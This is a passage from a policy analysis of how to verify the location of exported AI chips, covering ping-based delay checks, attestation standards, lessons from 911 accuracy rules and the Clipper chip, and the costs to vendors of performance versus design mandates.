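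Other published figures vary, partly because they describe different things. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the Chip Security Act, says that pings can place a chip within about 50 miles. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), CSET puts accuracy at about 20 miles at best, which is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. In *BFT-PoLoc* (2024), a system designed to tolerate some dishonest landmarks located its targets within 100 km over a large fraction of the area tested. The design note cites a median error below 100 km, but half of the errors are larger than the median. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), gives a range of 10 km to 1,000 km, depending on the algorithm and the circumstances.

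IAPS separates the general problem of finding a chip from what it calls the anti-smuggling problem, which is only to verify that the chip is not in a restricted country. It considers the narrower problem close enough to solved that vendors should probably add the function as soon as possible. This narrower test seems the right one for a rule to use. A chip would pass if the area where all its circles overlap contained no part of a restricted country, however large that area was. The June 2026 amendment to the Chip Security Act already has this form, since it concerns diversion to "destinations of concern" and specifies no distance.

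A test tied to the declared site would catch a chip that had got only as far as Thailand, which an exclusion test would miss. But such a test needs a landmark very close to the site, because a limit of 20 miles (32 km) corresponds to a round trip of about a third of a millisecond. Commerce could sensibly use exclusion as the legal test and ask questions when reply times change without explanation.

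Sites near a border will often need evidence beyond network delay measurements. Extra landmarks are affordable, since *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) puts the cost of a whole network at between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year, but they can't remove the error caused by indirect cable routes. The design note suggests adding authenticated satellite positioning at such sites. This would require an antenna and the owner's cooperation, and a smuggler might still record a genuine signal and replay it elsewhere. The alternative is to inspect the site in person.

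### What the rule has to fix

Exclusion sets the threshold, but a performance rule needs several other terms before a vendor can know whether its product complies. The wording below illustrates such a rule for the chip in Johor. Its numbers are invented, and Commerce could reasonably choose others.

| Term | Possible wording |
|---|---|
| Quantity measured | The area in which the chip must lie, given its signed replies and the fastest speed at which a signal can travel |
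| Threshold | No part of that area is in a destination of concern |
| Confidence | A chip at its approved site passes at least 99.9% of checks |
| Share of chips | Every covered chip, with no averaging between sites or countries |
| Frequency | Once a week, at a time the verifier picks |
| Offline and in-transit chips | First reply within 60 days of shipment; after 14 days of silence, an inspector must see the chip |
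| Assumed adversary | An operator with the chip in its possession, full control of its own network and $10 million to spend |
| Test procedure | An independent laboratory times chips on working networks in the region, then tries to fake their location |
| Failed check | Repeat within 48 hours, then a written explanation, then an inspection |

The quantity measured is easy to get wrong because there are two ways to convert time into distance. One uses the physical limit, as this section has so far, and the other, which the design note recommends, uses a calibrated curve. To calibrate it, the landmarks ping one another over known distances, and the verifier draws a curve that about 95% of the results fall below. The curve usually gives a much smaller area than the physical limit, since real traffic moves more slowly than light in a straight fibre. But it is sometimes wrong, and a rich adversary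 can deliberately make it wrong.

Suppose ordinary replies in a region cover only 50 km for each millisecond of round trip. A verifier calibrated to that speed would conclude from an 8 ms reply that the chip is within 400 km. An adversary with *dark fibre* (a private, uncongested line) could keep the chip 700 km away and still reply in time. Avellar and Grunewald list dark fibre among the ways to evade location checks, but it is a danger mainly when the verifier relies on calibration. It would not help the adversary if the verifier used the physical limit, which is 800 km for an 8 ms reply. Verifiers should therefore use the physical limit to decide whether a chip passes, and the calibrated estimate to choose which sites to investigate.

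A confidence figure can be similarly misleading. It suits accidental errors, such as those from a congested link, which affect some share of checks more or less at random, but it makes little sense for cheating. If a smuggler learns how to extract the keys from one model of chip, a danger that Tee and Happel raise, the method may work on every chip of that model the smuggler has. A mechanism could then pass 99.9% of honest chips and also pass every smuggled one. The rule therefore needs to specify the assumed adversary separately. IAPS expects delay-based checks to dissuade most cheats but considers them open to manipulation by moderately or highly capable ones. A vendor can't design for "significant confidence" without knowing how capable an adversary it has to stop.

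The share of chips that must pass matters because smugglers choose which chips to move. A requirement that 95% of a million exported chips pass would let 50,000 go unaccounted for, and a vendor could comply even if all of them were in China. For the same reason, a vendor should not be able to offset poor results at a site in one country with good results from another.

### False alarms and silent chips

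More frequent checks catch a missing chip sooner but also produce more false flags. If one million chips abroad were checked once a week by a method that wrongly flags 0.1% of them, there would be about 1,000 false flags a week, or 52,000 a year. Even if 100 chips left their sites in a given week and the method caught them all, ten out of every eleven flags would be false. The ten government employees in the Congressional Budget Office's estimate for the Act would each have to clear about 100 wrongly flagged chips a week, besides their other work. A critic writing in Tech Policy Press expected the burden of reporting false positives to fall on law-abiding American firms, and these numbers make that a fair concern.

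Requiring a chip to fail the check twice would cut false flags from 1,000 a week to one if errors were independent. They won't be, because all the chips in a data centre share its connection. A rerouted cable can make ten thousand of them fail together and keep failing until someone repairs it. The design note therefore recommends comparing results over hours or days before flagging a chip. Counting failures by site would also help, since one phone call is enough to follow up ten thousand failures with a single cause. If a rule set a maximum rate of false alarms without specifying whether it counts checks, chips or sites, vendors could choose whichever made their rate look best.

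The same critic objected that it is fairly easy to route a ping through a proxy or disable it. The proxy objection is weak against a signed, timed check, because a proxy without the chip's key would have to forward the challenge to the distant chip and wait for the reply, which takes longer. The objection about disabling is much stronger, because a rule that penalised only wrong answers would not catch someone who unplugged the chip.

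Chips that have not been smuggled also stop reporting their location. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, whose operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of a million would lose about 4,500 a year to breakdowns, or nearly 90 a week. Repairs, power cuts and storage as spares would take more offline. The rule must give owners a way to report why a chip is offline, and someone must check a sample of the reports. Otherwise owners will routinely report chips smuggled to China as broken.

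Pings can verify a chip's location only after someone installs and connects it, so they can't detect diversion during shipping or storage as it happens. A deadline for the first reply partly closes this gap. If a chip hasn't answered within 60 days of leaving the factory, the verifier knows that the delay needs explaining, though by then a smuggler may have had the chip for most of that time.

A failed check rarely proves smuggling. Pings can't prove that a chip is far away, so a check usually fails because the reply is slow or missing, which shows only that the owner hasn't proved the chip is nearby. Automatic penalties would be unfair on that evidence. Avellar and Grunewald would instead use pings as the first line of detection and follow up anomalies with a video or on-site inspection. The rule should also specify the order of those steps and who pays for the visit.

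Nvidia's own tracking requirement, announced on 30 November, leaves much of this open. It requires foreign *neoclouds*, companies that rent out GPUs, to use software called Fleet Intelligence. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations*, it relies on server data and communication delays, and covers over 100,000 GPUs. But according to Voltgrid News, Nvidia gave no starting date, no list of covered models and no consequence for an operator that declines. A company can fill such gaps later by talking to its customers, but leaving them in a binding rule would invite disputes.

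### Which methods would qualify?

Only physical inspection and ping-based verification met CSET's four criteria (verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable). Besides the methods already mentioned, CSET rejected mail-in inspections and topology-based location, which infers a chip's position from the networks around it. Feldgoise told Tavenner that all the rejected methods fall short on security, and some also fall short on accuracy or verifiability.

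The more accurate methods of locating a chip tend to be less secure. By IAPS's figures, satellite positioning is accurate to between 3 and 100 metres under most conditions, and topology-based methods to between 50 and 500 metres. Pings are hundreds or thousands of times less accurate. But IAPS says that someone can fake a satellite signal with about $200 of equipment, and satellite signals often don't reach the inside of a data centre. If Commerce required location within 500 metres but didn't require methods to withstand adversaries, the methods that complied most easily would be among the easiest to fool.

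Unlike CSET, Avellar and Grunewald rate random return requests, a type of mail-in inspection, as highly effective, on a par with pings and site visits. An official would pick a serial number at random and give the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. This works like a very slow ping, because the deadline limits how far away the chip can have been. The limit is loose, since a cargo flight from southern China to Singapore takes only a few hours. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that an owner might also send a replica or move the serial number to another chip, and they suggest training embassy staff to spot both. CSET's doubts about security seem justified unless the staff can also power up the chip and check its key.

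Physical inspection needs the same precaution. In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants filled a site with non-working replica servers that carried manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, while the real servers were already in China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who only counted boxes and read stickers would have passed the site. Inspection meets the "secure" criterion only if the inspector confirms that the machines work, and preferably has some of them sign a challenge. A rule that accepts inspections therefore has to specify what the inspector does.

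The four criteria are good for screening methods, but they include no numerical thresholds. CSET would have BIS begin by accepting any method that meets them, so somebody must decide how accurate a method has to be, and for which sites.

### Accuracy rules for emergency calls

American regulators have set numerical rules for location accuracy before. In 1996 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered mobile phone companies to be able to locate emergency (911) callers to within 125 metres in about two-thirds of cases by October 2001. The FCC let the companies choose the technology.

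The FCC revised the figures in 1999, before the deadline, because two technologies had emerged with different strengths. Companies that relied on equipment in the phone had to locate 67% of calls within 50 metres and 95% within 150 metres. Companies that relied on their network of masts had to locate 67% within 100 metres and 95% within 300 metres. Setting two distances, each with its own percentage, improved on a single figure because it limited both typical and large errors. But the rule was no longer neutral between technologies, since the FCC had set looser limits for the less accurate one.

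The large national companies were still not ready by the October 2001 deadline, and the FCC agreed to new schedules, some of which ran to the end of 2005. Several companies missed that date too.

Another dispute was over the area the percentages covered. For years companies could average their results over a wide area, so good performance in one place hid failures in another. In 2010 the FCC required them to meet the standard in each county or each emergency call centre's territory. Chip regulators would face the same choice, and averaging would do more harm there because smugglers can look for places where checks work badly.

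By 2015 so many people were calling from indoors that the FCC wrote another set of rules. Companies had to supply either a street address with a floor or room, or a position within 50 metres, for 40% of calls after two years, rising to 80% after six. The FCC also required an independently run test bed, which let companies estimate their error even though they usually don't know where a real caller was standing. Testers placed phones at known points in different kinds of buildings and terrain and recorded how accurate each technology was. Companies then combined those results with records of how often each technology had supplied the location in real calls.

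In 2019, the emergency-call rules added a requirement that the reported height be within 3 metres of the true height for 80% of indoor calls from capable phones, as measured in the test bed. The three national phone companies missed the first deadline, in April 2021, and that June each agreed to pay $100,000 and start supplying the data. But companies could report height above a mathematical model of the Earth's surface, which a dispatcher can't readily convert into the floor number a firefighter needs. A chip rule would make the same mistake if it asked for kilometres when the question is whether a chip is in China.

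The FCC's experience suggests that a chip regulator could start with a modest accuracy requirement and tighten it, but should expect to wait years for full compliance even from large, capable companies. The test bed is the part of the FCC's approach most worth copying. Testing chips at known sites on working networks in Malaysia, Vietnam and elsewhere would soon show how many fail the location check even when their reported location is correct, a rate that can't be calculated from the speed of light.

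The comparison does not hold for the other kind of error, because someone who calls 911 wants to be found and keeps the phone switched on. The FCC could therefore treat errors as accidental effects of buildings and radio conditions, and a result of 80% in the test bed was a fair guide to performance in real calls. A smuggler would look for the conditions that cause the other 20% of results and recreate them for every chip. Failures are also easier to notice with emergency calls, because someone complains when an ambulance goes to the wrong address, whereas the verifier records a pass when a smuggler successfully fakes a chip's location. A test bed for chips would therefore need a team paid to cheat, with the money and equipment that the rule's writers assume a smuggler has.

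## What does naming the mechanism give verifiers, and at what cost?

The specimen rule for Johor would let Nvidia and AMD build different timing systems, provided both passed the tests. A design-prescriptive mandate would make them build the same system, so its drafters would have to settle many engineering questions in advance.

### What the rule would have to specify

First, the rule would have to specify how each chip gets its secret key. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues), a guide from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), describes two ways. The factory can generate the key and copy it into the chip, or the chip can generate its own key and never release the secret half. Copying is riskier, because anyone who reads the key on its way through the factory can later forge the chip's replies. According to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and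 Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025), the factory burns a unique key into each Nvidia H100 that nobody can change afterwards.

Someone also has to certify that a given public key belongs to a genuine chip. For the security processors in its networking equipment, Nvidia supports only certificates that trace back to its own root certificate. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares designs for data-centre hardware, describes an alternative in which a device's operator issues the certificate. In Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust, the key behind that certificate comes partly from a factory secret and partly from random data that the operator can add when the device arrives, so a thief who had copied only the factory secret could not forge the device's replies. This protects an operator who distrusts its suppliers, but in export control the operator is the party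 under suspicion, so a rule would do better to name the vendor or an independent authority as the certifier.

The rule would also have to fix the format of the challenge and reply. Birkholz and colleagues list three ways to show that evidence is fresh: a timestamp from a trusted clock, a random number from the verifier, or an identifier broadcast to many devices at once. For a timed check, the random number is the obvious choice. The rule would still have to specify the length of the number, the signature algorithm and what else the chip signs, such as a digest of its firmware. It would also have to specify whether the chip signs every timed reply or signs only once, when the connection opens. Signing every reply ties each measurement to the chip but adds processing time. If the chip signs only once, the landmark server may end up timing whichever machine holds the connection.

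That machine is usually the server's ordinary processor. The design note discussed earlier, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, would let this processor pass messages along but never create them, so the AI chip would have to sign them. A rule might need to name the component inside the chip that signs, which is hard for an outsider to identify. Gu and colleagues found that Nvidia attributed attestation on the H100 to one security processor in a talk and to another in its patents. They think the difference doesn't matter for security, since both processors are inside the trusted part of the chip. But it would matter to an official drafting a rule, who would have to ask Nvidia which processor it is.

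Landmark servers need sites and operators. Transformer reports an estimate of 100 to 500 servers. The design note proposes concentrating them near the borders of restricted countries and connecting them directly to the internet providers that chip owners use, because a cloud company's private network can add delay. Avellar and Grunewald would have chip manufacturers run the servers, while CSET recommends a third party certified by BIS, to avoid conflicts of interest. CSET's choice seems better, because a manufacturer running the servers would be judging its own customers. The operator must also guard the servers well, because an adversary who takes over one can falsify its timings.

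The rule must also specify how often chips answer and who starts the exchange. In the design note, the chip's side opens the connection because firewalls usually block incoming pings. Avellar and Grunewald would have BIS periodically ask exporters or owners to start a check. An owner with something to hide would delay, so such a rule needs a deadline as well as an interval, such as one check a week within an hour of notice.

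Finally, the rule must specify how the verifier reports the result. A bare pass or fail reveals little about the customer, but a regulator can't recalculate the result unless the report includes the reply times, the landmark servers involved and the chip's signature. Intel's (2026) sample report for Nvidia chips gives one overall verdict, followed by each chip's model, unique identifier and firmware checks. A location rule would have to add fields for the timings. European rules for tachographs, the devices that record truck drivers' hours, go into comparable detail.

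### What verifiers gain

Suppose six vendors each have their own verification method, and five bodies (BIS, an accredited auditor and three allied governments) want to check chips. Each body would have to connect to each vendor's method, requiring up to 6 × 5 = 30 integrations. With a common interface, each vendor and verifier would implement it once, requiring 6 + 5 = 11 implementations. The difference would grow over time, because a vendor that redesigned its own method for a new chip could force all five verifiers to update their software, whereas a new chip with the common interface would require no update.

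A common interface reduces integration work only if there are several verifiers. With one verifier, six vendors need six integrations without a common interface and seven with it. CSET recommends a centralised system of ping-based verification. If BIS adopted one and nobody else checked the chips, this argument for a common interface would no longer apply.

Comparable error rates would be useful even to a single verifier. If 2% of one vendor's chips in Johor failed their checks and only 0.1% of another's did, BIS would have good reason to investigate the first vendor's chips or customers, provided both vendors used the same landmark servers, timing method and pass mark. If each vendor used its own method, the first vendor's might just be stricter, and a vendor could design a lenient method to avoid scrutiny.

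A common mechanism could also help after resale. Avellar and Grunewald note that under current law, Nvidia and the server makers are not responsible for what happens once a distributor resells their chips, unless they know that the reseller intends to divert them. CSET wants a single body to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be and checking that it is there, however many times the chip is resold. That body could be BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party. If the designer is responsible, a proprietary method is enough, because the designer can keep using it whoever owns the chip. The case for a common mechanism is stronger if the responsible body handles chips from several designers, or if a designer goes out of business and someone else must take over the checks.

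Allied governments have a further reason to want a common procedure, because an outside verifier of Nvidia chips currently depends on Nvidia. Intel's attestation service, Trust Authority, can check the H100 and the newer B200, but it normally forwards the chip's evidence to a service that Nvidia runs. If Nvidia's service is down, Intel's returns an error. Intel also offers a local checker, but it still needs Nvidia to supply the expected measurements of approved firmware and to confirm that the chip's certificates remain valid. Nvidia collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity through its service. A cloud customer may not mind this, but an allied government investigating smuggling might not want to tell Nvidia which chips it is checking.

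Verifiers' dependence on the vendor would be harder to accept under a treaty. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how countries such as the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Remote location checks would spare each side from admitting inspectors to its data centres and might reveal only a chip's general location. But Chinese inspectors would be unlikely to rely on a service that an American company could switch off. If the procedure were published, the vendor could give inspectors its root certificates and firmware measurements in advance, and they could run the checks themselves. They would still depend on the vendor for new measurements after each firmware update, and they would have to trust that it had kept no copies of the chips' secret keys.

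### Fixing the evidence but not the circuit

Verifiers can have most of these benefits from an interface standard, which fixes the evidence but leaves the circuits and software to each vendor.

Birkholz and colleagues provide a vocabulary for such a standard in an IETF document that defines roles but no message format. The *attester* is the device that produces evidence about itself. The *verifier* checks the evidence against expected values and the manufacturer's statements, and the *relying party* uses the verifier's result to make a decision. For the chip in Johor, the attester would be the chip with its server, the verifier might be the company running the landmark servers, and the relying party would be BIS. A rule could give each separate duties.

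The Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) supplies many of the messages. It comes from DMTF, an industry standards body, and became an international standard in February 2026 as ISO/IEC's *Security protocol and data model (SPDM) collection* (2026). In an SPDM exchange, one component requests another's certificates, sends it a challenge and receives a signed reply. It can also request signed measurements of the other component's firmware. These exchanges mostly take place inside one computer, so a distant verifier needs a second format to carry the evidence over the internet. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) describes which of the IETF's formats are complete, and a May 2026 draft (IETF, 2026) would put SPDM evidence into one of them.

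| What a common interface needs | Standard or proposal | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Names for the roles | IETF's RATS architecture (RFC 9334) | Published for information, not as a formal standard |
| Messages for certificates, signed replies and firmware measurements | SPDM | International standard |
| A signed token that carries evidence or results | Entity Attestation Token (RFC 9711) | Proposed standard since 2025 |
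| A shared vocabulary for results | Two IETF documents | Drafts |
| A way to put SPDM evidence into a token | One IETF document | Draft |
| A timed exchange with landmark servers | Designs such as *Location Verification for AI Chips* | Proposals |

The part specific to location is therefore the least developed. A law that required only "support for SPDM" would not be enough, because SPDM lets vendors define their own messages. Two vendors could both comply and still put the timed reply in messages that only their own software can read. The law would need a *profile*, a list of the messages, options and algorithms that every vendor must support. The industry has already written an SPDM profile without a law, adding it in 2023 to the attestation requirements in Open Compute Project (2020). Transformer reported that when the Semiconductor Industry Association and other groups objected to the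 original Chip Security Act in July 2025, they asked for a "technical feasibility and standardization review" before any legislation. That review would have delayed the bill, but asking for a review of standards is reasonable.

Nvidia's chips already have many of the necessary parts. Gu and colleagues found that the H100 uses SPDM to set up an encrypted connection with the software on its server, and Nvidia's attestation service issues its results as Entity Attestation Tokens. Intel's software can collect evidence from the H100, H200, B100 and B200. Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia have drafted a common format for results that cover an Intel processor and a GPU together (Yeluri, Kumar and colleagues, 2026, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)*).

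The evidence that AMD's chips support SPDM is thinner. AMD lists "DICE Identity & Attestation" among the features of its MI350 series. DICE is an industry method for deriving a device's identity keys, so the listing shows that the chips can prove their identity but not that they support SPDM. Some GPUs for rent offer no attestation of this kind, which is why Alpay and Alpay identify a chip by its physical characteristics instead. An interface rule would have to exempt such chips or accept another kind of evidence.

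A common format for results can save work even if the evidence stays proprietary. One body could learn all six vendors' methods and issue the same kind of result to the five organisations in the earlier example. That also takes 6 + 5 = 11 integrations, but the five organisations would have to trust that body, since they could no longer check the chips themselves. BIS might accept results from an auditor it had accredited. Treaty inspectors probably would not, and would prefer a common format for the evidence itself.

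### What a valid signature can't show

An interface standard cannot guarantee that a chip protects its key well. Birkholz and colleagues describe several levels of protection, from an operating system that separates the key from other programs to special hardware that resists attempts to open the chip, disturb its power supply or read the key from its electrical emissions. Chips at either end of this range can produce equally valid signatures. The manufacturer can add a signed statement about how the chip stores its keys, but the verifier must then trust the manufacturer. Scher and Thiergart call protection of the private key the main security issue for remote location checks.

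Nvidia designed the existing protection on its AI chips for *confidential computing* rather than export control. Confidential computing keeps a cloud customer's data secret from whoever controls the server. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia assumes an attacker may remove the GPU or tamper with its connections, but will not open the chip's packaging to probe the wiring inside. They consider such probing difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That risk gives export control some protection too, since a smuggler gains nothing from the key of a chip that no longer works. But a smuggler with thousands of chips could sacrifice a few dozen to look for a way to extract the key without ruining the chip.

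A rule that fixes the interface therefore needs a separate requirement for key protection. The regulator could set a performance standard, such as resistance to attack by a laboratory with a given budget, or prescribe the circuit that stores the key. Prescribing the circuit would give every chip the same protection, provided the factory built it correctly.

### Obsolescence, offline sites and shared flaws

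Cryptography changes faster than most regulations. Nvidia's documentation for some of its switches specifies SPDM 1.1 and a type of signature that a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge. In June 2025, DMTF and several partners announced that SPDM would support algorithms meant to withstand such computers (DMTF, 2025). A rule that had made the older signatures compulsory would now need revising. Incorporating a published standard doesn't avoid the problem, because a federal rule adopts a particular edition and the agency must amend the rule to adopt the next. BIS could do that fairly quickly, since it is exempt from the usual rulemaking procedures. If Congress had put the algorithm in the statute, only Congress could change it.

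Named mechanisms also work poorly at some sites. A ping can't reach an *air-gapped* data centre, which has no outside network connection, and some of the most sensitive computing happens in these data centres. CAIS Action Fund notes that the Chip Security Act would allow periodic on-site audits there. This solves the problem for the Act, which accepts several methods, but a rule that required pings everywhere would need an exemption for offline sites. Smugglers would then have a reason to claim that their sites were offline.

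Unusual chip designs raise a similar difficulty. A rule that assumed one chip, one key and one host processor would fit many current servers, but not a processor made from an entire silicon wafer or a large cabinet of chips with a single network connection. Birkholz and colleagues describe a comparable case, a large router in which each circuit board produces its own evidence and the main board, which alone can contact the verifier, collects the evidence and sends it on. An interface standard could allow this arrangement for AI chips, although the reply times would locate only the unit with the network connection. If the rule prescribed a circuit for every chip, a company with an unusual design might have to add useless hardware.

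The most serious drawback of naming the mechanism is that every vendor's chips could have the same flaw. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes the Act, notes that vendors sell the same chips to American government, military and infrastructure customers. An adversary who found a weakness in the required mechanism might learn where those chips were or even disable them. The risk of disabling chips applies mainly to kill switches, which the June 2026 amendment leaves out of the mandate. A mechanism that only signs random numbers would give an attacker less to exploit. Letting vendors choose their own mechanisms would not spread the risk very widely, because Nvidia sells so many of the covered chips that a flaw in its design would affect most of them. But a flaw in a prescribed circuit would also affect chips from AMD and every other vendor.

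### The Clipper chip

The Center's historical example is the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. Clipper encrypted telephone calls but gave the police a way to listen. The National Security Agency (NSA) designed it and kept the encryption algorithm, Skipjack, secret. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies were each to hold half of a copy of it. When a call began, the chip sent a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field, which identified the chip and contained an encrypted copy of the key for that call. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could record this field, obtain both halves of the chip's key and decrypt the conversation.

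The government specified Clipper's mechanism in full but never made it compulsory. In February 1994 it adopted Clipper as a voluntary standard, hoping that federal purchases and easier export licences would establish the chip in the market. To reassure critics, it had let five outside cryptographers examine Skipjack, the chip's encryption algorithm, and they found it strong.

The flaw was in another part of the system. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a prototype of the technology and found that the receiving device used only a 16-bit checksum to decide whether an access field was genuine. A checksum that short has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could find a false field that would pass by trial and error. The user would then have strong encryption, and the field would be useless to the police. Blaze had found a way for users to shut the government out, which is nearly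 the opposite of the Center's description of the flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access through the back door.

His finding makes Clipper a closer parallel to location verification than the Center's account suggests. In the corresponding failure, a chip in China would pass every check because its owner had learned to produce acceptable replies. BIS would then be relying on false results from a mechanism it had ordered the whole industry to install.

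Clipper also failed commercially. Privacy groups and technology companies had opposed it from the start, so Blaze's discovery was only one of its problems. According to the Center, only one commercial phone included the chip, and it lost its support in the administration and Congress. Customers could reject Clipper by not buying it, but under a chip mandate, a foreign customer who disliked the mechanism would have to give up American AI chips altogether, which is a much harder choice while those chips remain the best available.

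Supporters of a mandate can fairly reply that Clipper was a secret design and a location standard need not be. Anyone can study SPDM, and a published timing procedure would let researchers look for mistakes before vendors put it into a million chips. Blaze found Clipper's flaw once he could test the technology, so wider review might have caught it earlier. Clipper was also meant to give the government access to private conversations, whereas CAIS Action Fund says ping-based software would not let anyone see what a chip was computing. Vendors could also fix many flaws with a firmware update, which was not possible for Clipper chips already inside phones.

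The strength of this reply depends on how much of the design is open. A published message format would expose mistakes like Clipper's checksum, but outsiders still couldn't see how a chip stores its key. Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct the H100's security system from patents, public talks and intercepted messages because Nvidia keeps most of it closed. A design-prescriptive mandate could require an open root of trust such as Caliptra in every chip, which may be the best reason to prescribe the circuit as well as the interface. But chips without Caliptra would need new hardware, and the June 2026 amendment's mandate excludes location mechanisms that require new hardware.

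## What do vendors gain from choosing their own mechanism?

A vendor whose chips lacked a prescribed root of trust would have to redesign them, even if it could prove their location more cheaply another way. A performance-based mandate avoids that expense. The saving depends on how much vendors differ, and is probably modest for Nvidia and large for small companies. Less evidence supports the other economic claim, that vendors invent better mechanisms when they are free to choose their own.

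### The economic argument

Suppose two vendors each have to show that none of their exported chips is in China. The larger one has a million chips at 1,000 sites and can add timed replies to software its customers already run. The smaller one has 2,000 chips at four sites and would have to buy a security processor and design it into its product. Inspectors charge $10,000 a visit and go to every site four times a year. With invented figures for the timed replies, the yearly costs might be:

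| Rule | Larger vendor | Smaller vendor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timed replies for everyone | $10 million | $2 million | $12 million |
| Inspections for everyone | $40 million | $0.16 million | $40.16 million |
| Each vendor chooses | $10 million | $0.16 million | $10.16 million |

Letting vendors choose their own mechanism saves $30 million compared with requiring inspections, but less than $2 million compared with requiring timed replies. If the drafters know which method suits the dominant vendor, they can get most of the industry-wide saving by prescribing it. However, the smaller vendor would then pay over twelve times more than it needed to.

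The two methods don't give quite the same result, although the comparison assumes they do. A smuggler who moves a chip the day after a quarterly inspection has about three months before the next one, while a weekly timed check would show within days that the chip had stopped responding. If the Commerce Department treated the two methods as equal, part of the smaller vendor's saving would come from providing less assurance.

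The small number of vendors also matters. In *Performance versus Design Standards in the Regulation of Pollution* (1987), David Besanko modelled an industry with few firms and found that neither kind of standard is always better. A firm under an emissions limit can comply partly by producing less, and firms in a concentrated industry already produce less than is good for their customers. A chip vendor could similarly comply with a location rule by refusing to sell to small buyers in Malaysia or Vietnam. This would cost the vendor little if it could sell the same chips elsewhere, but honest buyers in those countries would lose access.

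Letting vendors choose their own mechanism may encourage innovation, because a vendor that finds a cheaper way to comply can use it at once and keep the saving. Under a design rule, it would first have to get the rule changed. But a pass-or-fail standard gives vendors no reason to exceed it. David Popp's *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990* (2003) gives an example. Before 1990, US rules in effect required new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90% of their sulphur dioxide. Inventors made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur. The 1990 law introduced tradable emission permits, which made every extra tonne removed worth money, and inventors then improved the removal rate too.

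Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins found something similar for insulation in new American homes in *Dynamic Incentives of Environmental Regulations* (1995). Builders insulated more when insulation was cheaper or energy was more expensive, but building codes had no detectable effect, perhaps because most builders already met them. These studies suggest that rewards matter more than the freedom to choose a method. They don't settle whether performance standards produce more innovation than design standards, and Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead found no systematic evidence on that question in any field.

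For chip vendors, the obvious reward is permission to sell. Tao Burga told Semiconductor Engineering, in *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, that verification would let vendors ship more chips to "semi-trusted" countries. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a company that resells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Nvidia's tracking tool if that helped it get approval. Commerce could therefore encourage better mechanisms by offering quicker licences to vendors that exceed the minimum.

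Outside firms might also compete to supply the verification, though a mandate that required a specific circuit inside the chip could shut them out. Perlo (2026), in *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*, reported that six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology had written to congressional leaders to support the Chip Security Act. One of them, GeoComply, already helps Amazon Prime Video and the BBC restrict their services to approved areas. The companies predicted faster export approvals and larger sales for chip vendors, but they presumably hope to gain customers themselves, so their forecast deserves some scepticism.

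### Which means would be cheapest for whom?

For Nvidia's recent GPUs, the cheapest mechanism is almost certainly software, because the chips can already sign statements about themselves (attestation) and many customers already run monitoring programs. However, Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool supports attestation only on Blackwell and newer chips, according to its setup guide, *DEB Installation*. The tool runs without attestation on the previous generation, Hopper, although the H100, a Hopper chip, can attest through other Nvidia software. Nvidia could probably close that gap with more programming. For older chips such as the A100, inspections may be cheaper than trying to build a secure check on hardware not designed for one.

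A cloud company that never releases its hardware can instead certify that it still has every chip, which is cheaper because it already needs an accurate inventory to plan repairs and replacements. Google, for example, designs its own accelerators and has run them mainly in its own data centres. Adding a signing circuit to such chips would take engineering time and give Commerce little information that an audited inventory wouldn't. The company would lose this advantage for any chips it sold to someone else's data centre.

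A start-up without a mature root of trust would do best to begin with inspections, since it has few sites to visit. It could buy a security processor for its next design. Scott Best of Rambus, which sells such processors, told Semiconductor Engineering that a chip could measure its own distance from trusted servers each time it starts. He said the chip has to authenticate those servers, because an operator could set up fake ones inside a private data centre to make the chip appear to be 5 ms from Google. In the usual check the server times the chip, so a rule that prescribed that exchange would exclude Best's method.

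Mark Tehranipoor, a professor at the University of Florida and co-founder of Caspia Technologies, described another unusual method that an air-gapped site might use, in which systems ping their neighbours and detect if one leaves. The systems can't determine their location, only whether they are still together, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group to avoid detection. An inspector could establish the group's location in person, then rely on the pings to reveal the removal of single machines between visits. This would be cheaper than inspecting every machine frequently, but someone would still have to return often enough to catch the theft of an entire cluster.

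New hardware can be expensive for reasons unrelated to the circuit. Erik Wood of Infineon, a German chipmaker, said that in 2020 his company considered adding location tracking to its chips, a process that would have used secure rooms at a subcontractor's plant. A $2 microcontroller would have become a $5 one, partly because Infineon would have had to order a minimum quantity and guarantee full use of the facility. An extra $3 is trivial on an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, but a minimum order could still hurt a start-up with few sales.

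The Act's one-year deadline rules out most hardware changes at first, and nobody can add a circuit to a chip already in a data centre, so vendors would start by choosing between software, inspections and certification. The freedom to choose a hardware mechanism would become valuable only with later generations of chips.

### Industry's objections

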